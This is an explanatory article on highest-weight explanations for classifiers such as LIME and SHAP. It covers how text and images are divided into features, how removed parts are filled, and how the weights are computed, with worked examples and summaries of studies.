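# Explaining a classifier's decision by showing its most heavily weighted features: word lists, highlighted text and cropped images

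## What a highest-weight explanation shows and what it is meant to tell the reader

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam" or photographs into "wolf" and "husky". Engineers usually build one by training a model on labelled examples, and the trained model is often so large that nobody can work out by reading it why a particular email went to the spam folder. One common remedy is a highest-weight explanation, which shows the user only the few parts of the input that counted most towards the decision, according to some numerical method.

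A highest-weight explanation usually takes one of two forms, depending on whether the classifier reads text or images. For a text, users see a short list of words with bars. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the widely used method LIME, gives a typical example for a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Green bars mark the words that count towards Christianity, magenta bars mark those that count towards Atheism, and the same words are highlighted in the post beside the list. For a photograph, users see the image with most of it greyed out. The same paper explains an image to which Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. It shows one picture per class, each keeping at most ten patches, all of which counted towards that class. The picture for "electric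 guitar" keeps the fretboard, which suggests why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

The 0.32 is a classifier score, which is the number (usually a probability) that a model gives to one class for one input. A feature is any part of the input that an explanation can name, here a word or a patch of the image. The classifier need not compute with features in that form. A network may turn each word into a long vector of numbers that a reader can't interpret, while the bar chart still lists words. The weight, shown by the bar, is the number that an explanation method gives to a feature for one prediction. It is positive if the feature supports the class and negative if the feature counts against it.

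Both displays are local explanations, meaning that they concern one prediction. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour in general, but it can look similar. For example, LIBRA, a book recommender described in *Content-Based Book Recommending Using Learning for Text Categorization*, learned a profile for science books whose top entries were the words "Zubrin" (9.85), "Smolin" (9.39) and "Trefil" (8.77). This list describes the whole profile, and plenty of science books contain none of the three words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal overall but have no effect on a particular prediction, or vice versa.

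### A linear classifier, where the list is exact

The simplest text classifier stores one number, a coefficient, for each word in its vocabulary. To score a text, it multiplies each coefficient by the number of times the word occurs, adds up the products, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a hotel chain has trained a classifier of this kind, whose constant is −1.1, to identify complaints, and a guest writes: "The refund desk refused my refund and the clerk was rude, but the room was lovely." The calculation below uses invented coefficients.

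| Word | Coefficient | Count | Weight for this prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | +0.9 | 2 | +1.8 |
| lovely | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| rude | +1.4 | 1 | +1.4 |
| refused | +1.1 | 1 | +1.1 |
| but | +0.3 | 1 | +0.3 |
| room | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| clerk | +0.1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| desk | +0.1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| the, my, and, was | 0 | 7 in all | 0 |

The weights add up to 3.1. Adding the constant brings the total to 2.0, which the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), turns into a probability of 0.88 for "complaint". Ignoring sign, the three largest weights belong to "refund", "lovely" and "rude". A tool that shows only supporting words would replace "lovely", the guest's one kind word, with "refused".

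Each number in the list is exact, because it is one of the products that the classifier added up. If both occurrences of "refund" are deleted, the total falls by 1.8, whatever else the message contains.

Even here, the weights add up for the total but not for the probability. Deleting "refund" lowers the probability by 0.33 and deleting "rude" lowers it by 0.24, but deleting both lowers it by 0.65, more than the two drops combined. The display also omits nine of the twelve words, which together contribute 1.4 to the total, compared with 1.7 from the three it shows.

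A neural network has no such table. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a linear model has a single set of coefficients that relates features to predictions across all inputs, whereas a complex model can be summarised this briefly only for one prediction at a time. Even that summary is an approximation, because a word's effect on the score depends on the words around it. "Rude" may push a network towards "complaint" in one sentence and away from it when it follows "never once". A single number per word has to average over such cases or ignore them.

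Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from fact-checking, where a model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The most heavily weighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A list of these words doesn't show that "Rodney" in the claim matched "Rodney" in the evidence, which is a large part of why the evidence supports the claim.

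### Weights for classifiers without coefficients

Several lines of research tried to give other classifiers something like the hotel table. An older one, on recommender systems, was about the effect on users. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study that Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl published in 2000 as evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept film recommendations. (Acceptance is a reasonable goal for a film service. For a diagnosis one would also want to know whether the patient's doctor was right to accept it.)

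Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, objected that the usual feature rankings describe a whole dataset and don't explain single decisions. They proposed using the gradient of the class probability, which measures how fast the probability changes as each feature changes slightly. For small images of handwritten digits, their method marked the missing strokes that would turn a "two" into an "eight" for the classifier. They also found that the explanation is blank where the probability has reached its peak, because the gradient there is zero. This is a weakness, since those are the predictions of which the classifier is most certain.

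Other methods hid one feature at a time and recorded the change in the score. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, showed how this goes wrong using the expression (1 OR 1). The expression equals 1, and it still equals 1 when either value is hidden. Both values therefore get a weight of zero, although together they determine the result. The same problem occurs when a message contains two insults, either of which is enough for the classifier.

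Their remedy was the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For a classifier, a feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the features could be added. In the example, the chance of a 1 is 3/4 when both values are unknown. Learning either value first raises that chance to 1, a gain of 1/4, and learning the second adds nothing. Each value comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/8. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the idea to single predictions. The time needed to try every combination grows exponentially with the number of features, so they estimated the values from a sample.

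Martens and Provost objected to the whole format in their 2014 paper *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. A document classifier may have a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words or more, and a vector with thousands of non-zero numbers explains nothing. The largest numbers alone show which words had the most impact, but not which combination of words led to the decision. Martens and Provost proposed to drop the numbers and show a minimal set of words whose removal changes the class. For the hotel guest that set is "refund" and "rude", because deleting both brings the total below zero and no single deletion is enough.

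LIME, introduced in 2016, fits a small linear model to a classifier's scores on altered copies of one input. It works with any classifier and produces a short table of weights for that input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this additive form, with one number per feature, and proposed Shapley values as the common standard.

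### What the reader is supposed to do with the list

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to help people decide whether to act on a single prediction and whether to rely on a model at all once it is deployed. They illustrate the first decision with a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The display lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use their knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction.

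For the second decision, the reader goes through several explained predictions and asks whether the model uses sensible evidence. The reader is looking for spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in the world, such as snow behind wolves. The paper mentions a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that exploits the number scores very well on held-out data from the same source, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, but a reader could spot it by seeing the ID number at the top of a list of reasons.

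Martens and Provost describe commercial uses for explanations of a classifier that kept advertisements off objectionable web pages. A customer wants to know why it blocked a particular page, a manager has to approve the model before it blocks thousands, and a developer needs to find out why it blocked a page by mistake.

The argument for all these uses is that readers know things about medicine, religion or wolves that a validation score does not measure, and can use that knowledge to judge a prediction if they can see what it was based on. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. LIME therefore limits the number of features it shows to K. The crowd workers who chose between two classifiers saw six words per explanation.

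The claim that nobody can take in thousands of weights is hard to dispute, but the paper doesn't settle how short the list should be. It uses a fixed length, K, and leaves the comparison of different lengths to later work. A short list also makes it more likely that readers' prior knowledge will mislead them. One of Martens and Provost's explanations for an "adult content" decision included the word "welcome", which looks like something the classifier picked up by accident. On reflection, they realised that the first page of an adult site often welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. The word was decent evidence, but a reader in a hurry could easily have counted it against the classifier.

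The argument has another gap. Knowing about flu lets the doctor determine whether sneezing is good evidence of flu, but not whether the software used the sneezing.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that makes the prediction convincing, whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the same distinction and warns that these models often produce answers that are highly plausible but not necessarily faithful.

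The newsgroup classifier shows why the difference matters for a list of words. The top words LIME found for it included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. If the list is faithful, these absurd reasons are useful because they expose a bad classifier. A list of "God", "faith" and "Bible" would have looked much better, but if the classifier had in fact relied on "Posting", that list would have reassured the reader about a model that deserved no trust. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with its explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

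Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure how plausible an explanation seems, rather than how faithful it is.

Good results from users don't show that an explanation describes the classifier accurately either. The two authors imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking words and distrust the punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight misrepresented what the classifier did. Sun therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, as a third property.

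We probably can't expect any short list to be perfectly faithful. A display of separate weights can be fully faithful only if the parts of the input contribute independently, as they do in the hotel classifier but not in most neural networks. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than simply label it faithful or unfaithful. The same method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

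## Dividing a text or image into parts and removing them

LIME and similar tools measure what a part of the input contributes by removing it and running the classifier again. Each altered version, called a perturbed copy, is the original input with some features removed or replaced. Someone must first decide what counts as a part and what, if anything, replaces it. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) complain that developers often reuse the settings of earlier tools without asking whether they suit the task. Different settings can produce different explanations of the same prediction, especially for images.

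### Dividing a text

The usual features for a text are its distinct words. Ribeiro and colleagues represent a text as a row of ones and zeros with one entry per distinct word, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The hotel guest's complaint about the refund desk has 16 words, 12 of them distinct, so its row has 12 entries and there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible copies, counting the original. Changing the entry for "refund" to 0 deletes the word in both places, so its weight can't show whether one occurrence mattered more than the other. The two matter equally in the linear classifier, but a neural network's output might depend heavily on the "refund" in "refused my refund" and hardly at all on the one in "the refund desk".

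A tool can also treat every position in the text as a feature. The message then has 16 features and 65,536 possible copies, and the two occurrences of "refund" get separate weights. This changes the display even for the linear classifier. Each "refund" now has a weight of +0.9, instead of +1.8 for the two together, so the three largest weights belong to "lovely" (−1.5), "rude" (+1.4) and "refused" (+1.1). "Refund" drops from first place to below the top three, although the message and the classifier are the same.

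A text can also be divided into phrases. Sokol and Flach point out that separate words lose any meaning they have only in combination, and they suggest including groups of consecutive words, known as n-grams. If the hotel's tool treated "refused my refund" as one feature, its weight would be +2.0, the largest of all. But readers can't see which word in a highlighted phrase is responsible for the phrase's weight. Overlapping phrases are also hard to remove separately, because deleting "refused my refund" removes part of "my refund and".

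Removing words from a text doesn't test the effect of word order, because the altered copies keep the remaining words in their original order. Suppose a classifier responds differently to "the clerk insulted the guest" and "the guest insulted the clerk". The list of heavily weighted words for either sentence can show that "clerk", "insulted" and "guest" matter, but not that it matters who insulted whom.

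### Dividing an image

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) explain in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that changing a single pixel rarely moves the classifier score much, because the information in an image generally lies in the relationships among many pixels. Tools therefore work with larger regions. The simplest division is a grid of squares, which cuts through objects wherever the lines fall. LIME normally uses superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and treats each patch as one feature.

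By default, LIME forms superpixels with the quickshift algorithm. Quickshift gives every pixel five coordinates, two for position and three for colour, and estimates the density of pixels around each one in this five-dimensional space. It then links each pixel to a nearby one where the density is higher. The links lead to local peaks in density, and all the pixels whose links end at the same peak form one superpixel. The user cannot directly set the number or size of the superpixels.

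SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) starts from the number of patches that the user wants. For N pixels and k patches, it places k centres on a regular grid with a spacing of S = √(N/k). With 50,176 pixels and 49 patches, the spacing is 32 pixels. The algorithm moves each centre slightly so that it doesn't sit on an edge, and then assigns every pixel to the nearest centre in its neighbourhood. "Nearest" takes account of both colour and position:

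D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² · m²)

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m sets how much position counts. Suppose a pixel lies 16 pixels from centre A and 24 from centre B, and its colour differs from A's by 20 units and from B's by 5. With m = 10, the distances are 20.6 to A and 9.0 to B, so the pixel joins B, whose colour is more like its own. With m = 40, they are 28.3 and 30.4, so the pixel joins A, which is closer. SLIC then moves each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels and repeats the assignment until the centres stop moving. Finally, it attaches any stray pixels to a neighbouring patch.

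In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues tested several of these algorithms on microscope images of blood cells. They trained a network to detect malaria. For each of 85 infected cells that it classified correctly, they compared the patch with the highest weight with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, quickshift with LIME's default settings scored 0.52 and SLIC scored 0.96. Quickshift with better settings scored 0.89, so most of the gap came from the settings, not the algorithm.

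These figures probably overstate the performance of every method except the standard version, because the researchers tuned the others to maximise this same overlap. A high overlap also shows only that an explanation is plausible, and the network may have based its decision on something else.

Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) report in *LIMEcraft* that automatic superpixels work poorly on overlapping objects, noisy images and patterns such as a zebra's stripes. Their program lets a user outline an object by hand, such as a mole on a patient's skin. It then divides the inside and outside separately, so that no superpixel crosses the outline.

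*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) presents DSEG-LIME, which divides an image using a segmentation foundation model, a large network trained on a vast number of images to outline whatever they contain. The method mainly uses a model called Segment Anything, which returns overlapping regions, such as a whole car as well as its doors and windscreen. DSEG-LIME discards regions smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with the car above its doors. Pixels that belong to no region join the nearest one. LIME then calculates weights for the regions at the top level of the tree. For more detail, a user can split the highest-weighted regions into their parts and recalculate the weights.

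The resulting displays are easier to read. In a picture of a dog playing the guitar, the highlighted areas follow recognisable objects more closely than with quickshift or SLIC. Knab and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an explanation can seem intuitive without matching how the model works. Suppose a classifier identifies guitars by their strings alone. If the whole guitar is one region, that region gets the high weight, and readers will assume that the classifier recognises guitars by their shape. Highlighting only a patch of strings would look odder but give readers a better idea of what the classifier uses.

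### What patches cannot express

Some cues, such as tint, are properties of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out one patch leaves the tint everywhere else, so every patch may get a small weight. A display of the top ten patches will still show ten, however small their weights, and a reader who sees a hat, a lamp and a piece of wall may conclude that the model recognises old-fashioned objects.

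Brightness, sharpness and the arrangement of objects raise the same problem. The weights for a face can show that the eyes and mouth matter, but not that the eyes have to be above the mouth.

One remedy is to change the suspected property directly. The program by Hryniewska and colleagues lets users alter the colour, shape or position of a region and compare the scores. They tried it on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes. For one image of a harmless mole, the network gave the correct class a probability of 55%. After they changed the mole's colour, it gave a different class, benign keratosis, a probability of 99.8%. Enlarging the mole made melanoma the most probable class, and so did removing the hairs across it. Highlighted patches could not have shown that the mole's colour was so important. However, this evidence comes from only one image, and the network was right only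 65% of the time. Hryniewska and colleagues also say that a specialist has to judge whether a given change should affect the diagnosis.

### A test on scanned documents

Superpixels, which are groups of similar pixels, suit photographs better than scanned documents. In a scanned invoice, the sharpest changes of colour are at the edges of letters, so the grouping algorithm breaks up words and merges margins. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how this affects LIME. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 400,000 scanned documents of 16 types. They then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused.

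The team compared quickshift and SLIC with plain grids and with rectangles that text-recognition software placed around blocks of text. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same document, using different random copies each time, and calculated the rank correlation between runs, where 1 means the regions came out in the same order every time. They also blacked out the regions from highest weight to lowest and averaged the classifier's scores along the way ("deletion", where lower is better). For a second score, they restored the regions in the same order, starting from a masked page ("insertion", where higher is better).

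| Division | Repeat-run correlation | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the good results of the text boxes to the way they follow the document's structure, but this is at best a partial explanation of repeatability. The most repeatable division was a grid of 16 rectangles that ignores the structure, and the correlation fell steadily as the number of regions grew, even with the text boxes intact. With fewer regions, LIME has fewer weights to estimate from the same number of copies.

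Text boxes do better on the insertion and deletion scores, but part of their advantage may come from the rest of the page never being blacked out. When the team made the rest of the page one more removable region, the insertion score dropped from 0.764 to 0.179.

Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that gives away their type, which makes it a spurious cue. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work that found that networks rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of their predictions, and that accuracy drops substantially when the codes are hidden. They checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes, the code ranked first in 15 of them. With SLIC, it was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, so anyone looking only at the top five would have missed it in the other 10, where its average rank was about 39. The code is small, and SLIC tends to merge it with the paper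 around it, which dilutes its weight.

The comparison is a little one-sided, because the 15 documents are the ones where the code ranked first with text boxes. Telnoff and colleagues don't report how SLIC ranked the code in the other 45. Still, the codes were a known weakness of networks trained on this collection, and most people would want a display to reveal such weaknesses, not hide them.

### Division compared with the choice of method

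Researchers have put more effort into the formulas that turn scores into weights than into dividing the input. Pihlgren and Främling tested whether this emphasis is justified. They combined each of five formulas, including those of LIME and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), with different divisions, numbers of copies and ways of choosing which patches to remove. They applied the more than 300 resulting combinations to 1,000 photographs and three networks, which took nearly a billion runs of the classifiers.

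To score an explanation, they covered the photograph in steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. If the explanation is accurate, the classifier score stays high for a long time when the least important pixels go first and collapses when the most important go first. The measure is the difference between the two average scores. With LIME's formula, replacing a 7 × 7 grid with SLIC patches raised it from 15.0 to 17.4 percentage points. Keeping the grid and switching between LIME, SHAP and two of the other formulas only moved it between 14.6 and 15.8. (The fifth formula scored lower, but they couldn't combine it with the better ways of choosing copies.)

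They also blurred the borders of the patches, so that each pixel's weight was a mixture of the weights of the patches around it. This improved the result for every formula, and with SLIC it raised LIME from 17.4 to 18.2.

The number of copies mattered far more than any of this. With randomly chosen patches, LIME's formula scored 6.8 for 50 copies and 24.1 for 400. Two of the simpler formulas scored 16.0 for 50 copies, much better than LIME's, which has to fit 49 weights and a constant and barely has enough data to do so with 50 copies. The choice of formula therefore matters unless the user can run the classifier a few hundred times.

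SLIC did better than a grid here and worse in the document study, but the two studies measured different things on different images. In a photograph, a change of colour often marks the edge of an object. Pihlgren and Främling add that nobody knows whether explanations that score higher on their measure are more useful to people.

### Removing words

Text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths, so a word can be deleted without putting anything in its place. Sokol and Flach count this as an advantage of text over images. But deleting a word can also break the sentence or change its meaning. Without "lovely", the hotel guest's message ends with "but the room was", and the broken ending may affect the output of a network trained on complete sentences. Deleting "never" from "the clerk was never rude" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning.

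Deleting a word also moves all later words forward by one position. To avoid this, some tools replace the word with a mask token, a placeholder that certain language models learned to fill in during pretraining. The texts later used to train such a model as a classifier may not contain the placeholder, in which case a text with many placeholders can be as unlike them as a text with many words missing.

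A language model can also replace the removed word. If "rude" is removed from "the clerk was rude, but the room was lovely", the model will probably fill the gap with another negative word, because of the "but". The classifier's score for "complaint" then stays high, so "rude" gets a low weight even though the classifier may have relied on it.

### Removing patches without hiding them

Most image classifiers can't process an image with missing pixels. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 slide small filters across the image and need a value at every pixel. A tool that removes a patch therefore has to choose a replacement value for its pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed patches out in their paper, while the LIME software by default fills each patch with that patch's mean colour.

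A patch's mean colour often resembles the patch it replaces. In one example from Sokol and Flach, a network classified a photograph as "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they replaced every patch except one with its mean colour, the probability was still 77%. With black instead, it fell to 9%. Filling each patch with its mean colour coarsely blurs the image, and the borders between patches still trace the dog's outline. In a larger test on 100 photographs, they compared mean colour with six fixed colours and with random ones. Mean colour consistently changed the score least, and it became less effective as the patches got smaller, because a small patch usually has nearly the same colour throughout. They recommend against using mean colour.

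Blurring the original has a similar weakness. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) completely blurred 2,000 photographs, and the network still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a blind guess among 1,000 classes. They also took 1,000 bird photographs, filled each bird's outline in four ways, and counted how many images a network still classified correctly. One way was inpainting, in which a second network generates content that fits the surroundings.

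| What fills the bird's outline | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The bird itself | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A grey shape shows only the bird's silhouette, which was apparently enough for the classifier to identify the bird in one image in eight. Even on the inpainted images, the classifier did much better than chance, perhaps because a lake or a branch narrows down which bird to expect.

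Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, found a picture on which every fixed colour they tried fails. It shows a band-aid, and the classifier's gradient (how the score responds to slight changes in each pixel) suggests that the patch with the band-aid influences the prediction. They ran LIME eight times and filled the removed patches with a different colour each time:

- the mean colour of the patch itself
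- the mean colour of the whole image
- the mean colour of the neighbouring patches
- black
- the median colour of the pixels along the image's border
- the median colour of the patches along the border
- the median of the neighbouring patches' mean colours
- the median of all the patches' mean colours

None of the eight runs gave the band-aid's patch the highest weight. Lindl and colleagues name two general causes for such failures, and both could apply to a band-aid. It is a plain strip of roughly one colour, so filling it with its mean colour changes it only slightly. Filling it with a different colour, such as black, leaves a strip with the outline of a band-aid, because the superpixel follows the band-aid's edges. If the classifier still recognises the strip, the score barely falls and the patch gets a low weight. An older inpainting method also failed on this picture, and only the one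 that Lindl and colleagues developed gave the band-aid's patch the highest weight.

### Copies unlike anything in the training data

A strong colour such as black or grey hides more, but it creates images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Agarwal and Nguyen show a photograph of a freight car to which the network gave a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car reduced this to 0.391. Greying out random patches of the background, with the car left visible, reduced it to 0.003. This larger drop more likely reflects how odd the copy looked than how much the background mattered. They also found that the network put about a fifth of 100,000 grey-patched copies of 200 photographs into three of its 1,000 classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and a mushroom called hen-of-the-wood.

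Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect and studied it systematically in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded what ResNet-50 predicted. For a photograph of a flatworm, it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. Across many images, once a quarter of the picture was black, most predictions were unrelated to the original content. It made little difference whether the squares covered the object or the background. Filling the squares with the mean colour or random colours instead of black caused about the same bias, and blurring them caused somewhat less.

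This undermines LIME, which relies on a copy's score depending on what is still visible. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same images with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-weighted squares. For ResNet-50, the lists for two colours overlapped barely more than random lists. The researchers also ran the usual check on an explanation, which is to remove the top squares and see how quickly the prediction changes. Removing random squares changed it about as quickly, so for this network the check can't distinguish a good explanation from an arbitrary one.

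Their solution uses a different type of network, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that describes the square and its position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can remove a region by deleting its tokens before these layers, without filling the gap. The transformer they tested usually kept its prediction even with large parts of the image gone, and when the prediction did change, the new class was related to the old one. Its LIME explanations no longer depended on a fill colour, and removing the squares they highlighted changed the prediction faster than removing random ones.

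Deleting tokens requires access to the inside of the model, whereas LIME is appealing because it needs only inputs and scores. Superpixels also don't line up with the square tokens of an image, so Jain and colleagues deleted every square that a superpixel touched, which removed more than the superpixel.

Retraining ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on photographs with half of the squares blacked out removed most of the bias. But the retrained network is a different network, so an explanation of its predictions may not hold for the one in use.

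Telnoff and colleagues still blacked out parts of images in 2026, without testing another colour for comparison, and they used the same type of network in which Jain and colleagues had found the bias. Their insertion and deletion scores therefore deserve some caution, although they trained the network on scanned pages, where black bars may be less unusual than in photographs.

### Filling the gap with plausible content

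Inpainting is meant to avoid both problems by hiding the patch while keeping the picture realistic. Agarwal and Nguyen built it into LIME and called the result LIME-G. They tested one photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, with both methods. With grey patches, the network gave the correct class almost no probability whichever patches were missing, and labelled four of the five copies shown "paper towel". With inpainted patches, the probability stayed high unless the dog's eye was gone, so the eye received the highest weight. On 2,000 photographs, LIME-G's explanations also located the labelled object slightly better than LIME's, with an error rate of 26.6% compared with 28.1%.

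The inpainting network, DeepFill, works well only if enough of the scene remains. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and removed everything around it, DeepFill filled the background with stray feathers and beaks.

Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer network that fills large gaps better, and named their version LILI. Superpixels rarely cover an object to its edge, and LaMa completes pictures so well that it can restore the object from the thin rim left visible. In a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa restored the rose hips this way, and the classifier recognised them as confidently as before. Lindl and colleagues therefore widen each gap by a few pixels before LaMa fills it. With 8 extra pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped.

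To measure realism, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares how a network responds to a set of real photographs and to a set of altered ones. A lower value means the two sets are more alike. LaMa's copies scored 6.7, the mean-colour copies 30.5 and DeepFill's copies 56.5, so by this measure DeepFill, the older inpainting method, was less realistic than flat patches of colour. But a low FID doesn't prove that anything was removed. A copy in which LaMa has redrawn the rose hips looks just as natural as one without them, and mean-colour copies may have a fairly low FID because they change so little.

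The explanations improved less than the pictures did. Lindl and colleagues used a crop score, which is lower (better) if the classifier still recognises the class in a small rectangle around the highest-weighted patches. On 100 photographs, the average was −1.63 for LIME and −1.82 for LILI with gaps widened by 3 pixels. With 8 pixels, the setting that removed the rose hips, it was −1.69. These differences are small compared with the variation between photographs, as the middle half of the scores spans more than one point.

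LILI is also slower. An explanation took 4.4 seconds with mean colour, about 9 with DeepFill and about 12 with LaMa.

The two inpainting studies conflict on whether LIME or LIME-G is more repeatable. Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 photographs ten times and measured how well the rankings of the top ten patches agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME scored 0.89, LILI 0.85 and LIME-G 0.72. Agarwal and Nguyen had found LIME-G more repeatable than LIME, but they compared whole heatmaps instead of the top ten patches, used 500 copies per run, and filled LIME's patches with grey instead of a mean colour. The difference in fill may explain much of the conflict. Grey copies often drove the classifier's score to nearly zero whichever patches were missing, which left LIME little to measure but noise, while mean-colour copies stay close to the original.

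Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons why inpainting somewhat reduces repeatability. The content of a gap depends on which other patches are missing, so the same patch doesn't always get the same replacement. The widened gaps also overlap, and removing one patch removes a strip of its neighbours.

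## Calculating a weight for each part

Once a tool can remove features and run the classifier on what remains, it still has to turn the scores into one number per feature. The methods for this differ mainly in which perturbed copies they use and how much each copy counts. A two-word review, "not bad", is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these scores for "positive" (the numbers are invented):

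| Text that remains | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| not bad | 0.9 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| nothing | 0.5 |

"Bad" alone makes a positive verdict very unlikely, and "not" alone makes it slightly less likely. Together they correctly make a positive verdict very likely.

The simplest method removes one word at a time from the full text. Without "not" the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so "not" gets a weight of 0.8. Without "bad" it falls to 0.4, so "bad" gets 0.5. Each weight is correct for removing that word alone, but the two add up to 1.3, while removing both words lowers the score by only 0.4. The method also fails when either of two features is enough on its own, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's (1 OR 1) example. LIME and SHAP therefore also use copies of the input with several features missing.

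### LIME step by step

LIME first generates perturbed copies at random. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, it randomly chooses how many features to keep and then which ones, so copies with few gaps are as common as copies with many. The text software still works much like this. For a text with d distinct words, it picks a random number from 1 to d and deletes that many words. The image software instead removes each superpixel with probability one half, so nearly every copy lacks about half of them. The calculations for "not bad" below treat words the same way, so each of the four versions is equally likely.

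The classifier then scores every copy, which takes most of the time. In 2016, using 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees, here 1,000) took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about 10 minutes. According to the LIME software's documentation, the defaults are now 5,000 copies for a text and 1,000 for an image.

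Next, LIME decides how much each copy counts. It gives the copy a closeness factor π, which is largest for copies that resemble the original. The 2016 formula is

π = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ (the bandwidth) sets how quickly the factor falls as the distance grows. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, write the image software's version as exp(−D² / 2ν²), with a default bandwidth ν of 0.25. The software measures D as the cosine distance between two rows of ones and zeros, the original's (all ones) and the copy's. This works out as D = 1 − √(1 − t), where t is the share of features missing, so it makes no difference which features they are. A copy with a tenth of its features missing has a factor of 0.98. With half missing the factor is 0.50, with three quarters missing it is 0.14, and with everything missing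 it is 0.0003.

Finally, LIME fits a linear model g to the scores. The model predicts each copy's score by adding a constant and the weights of the features that are present. LIME looks for the weights with the smallest loss:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all copies. For each copy z, f(z) is the classifier's score, z′ is the row of ones and zeros, and g(z′) is the linear model's prediction. The full objective is L + Ω(g), where Ω penalises complicated explanations. In the 2016 paper, Ω is infinite if more than K weights are nonzero, which keeps LIME's lists short.

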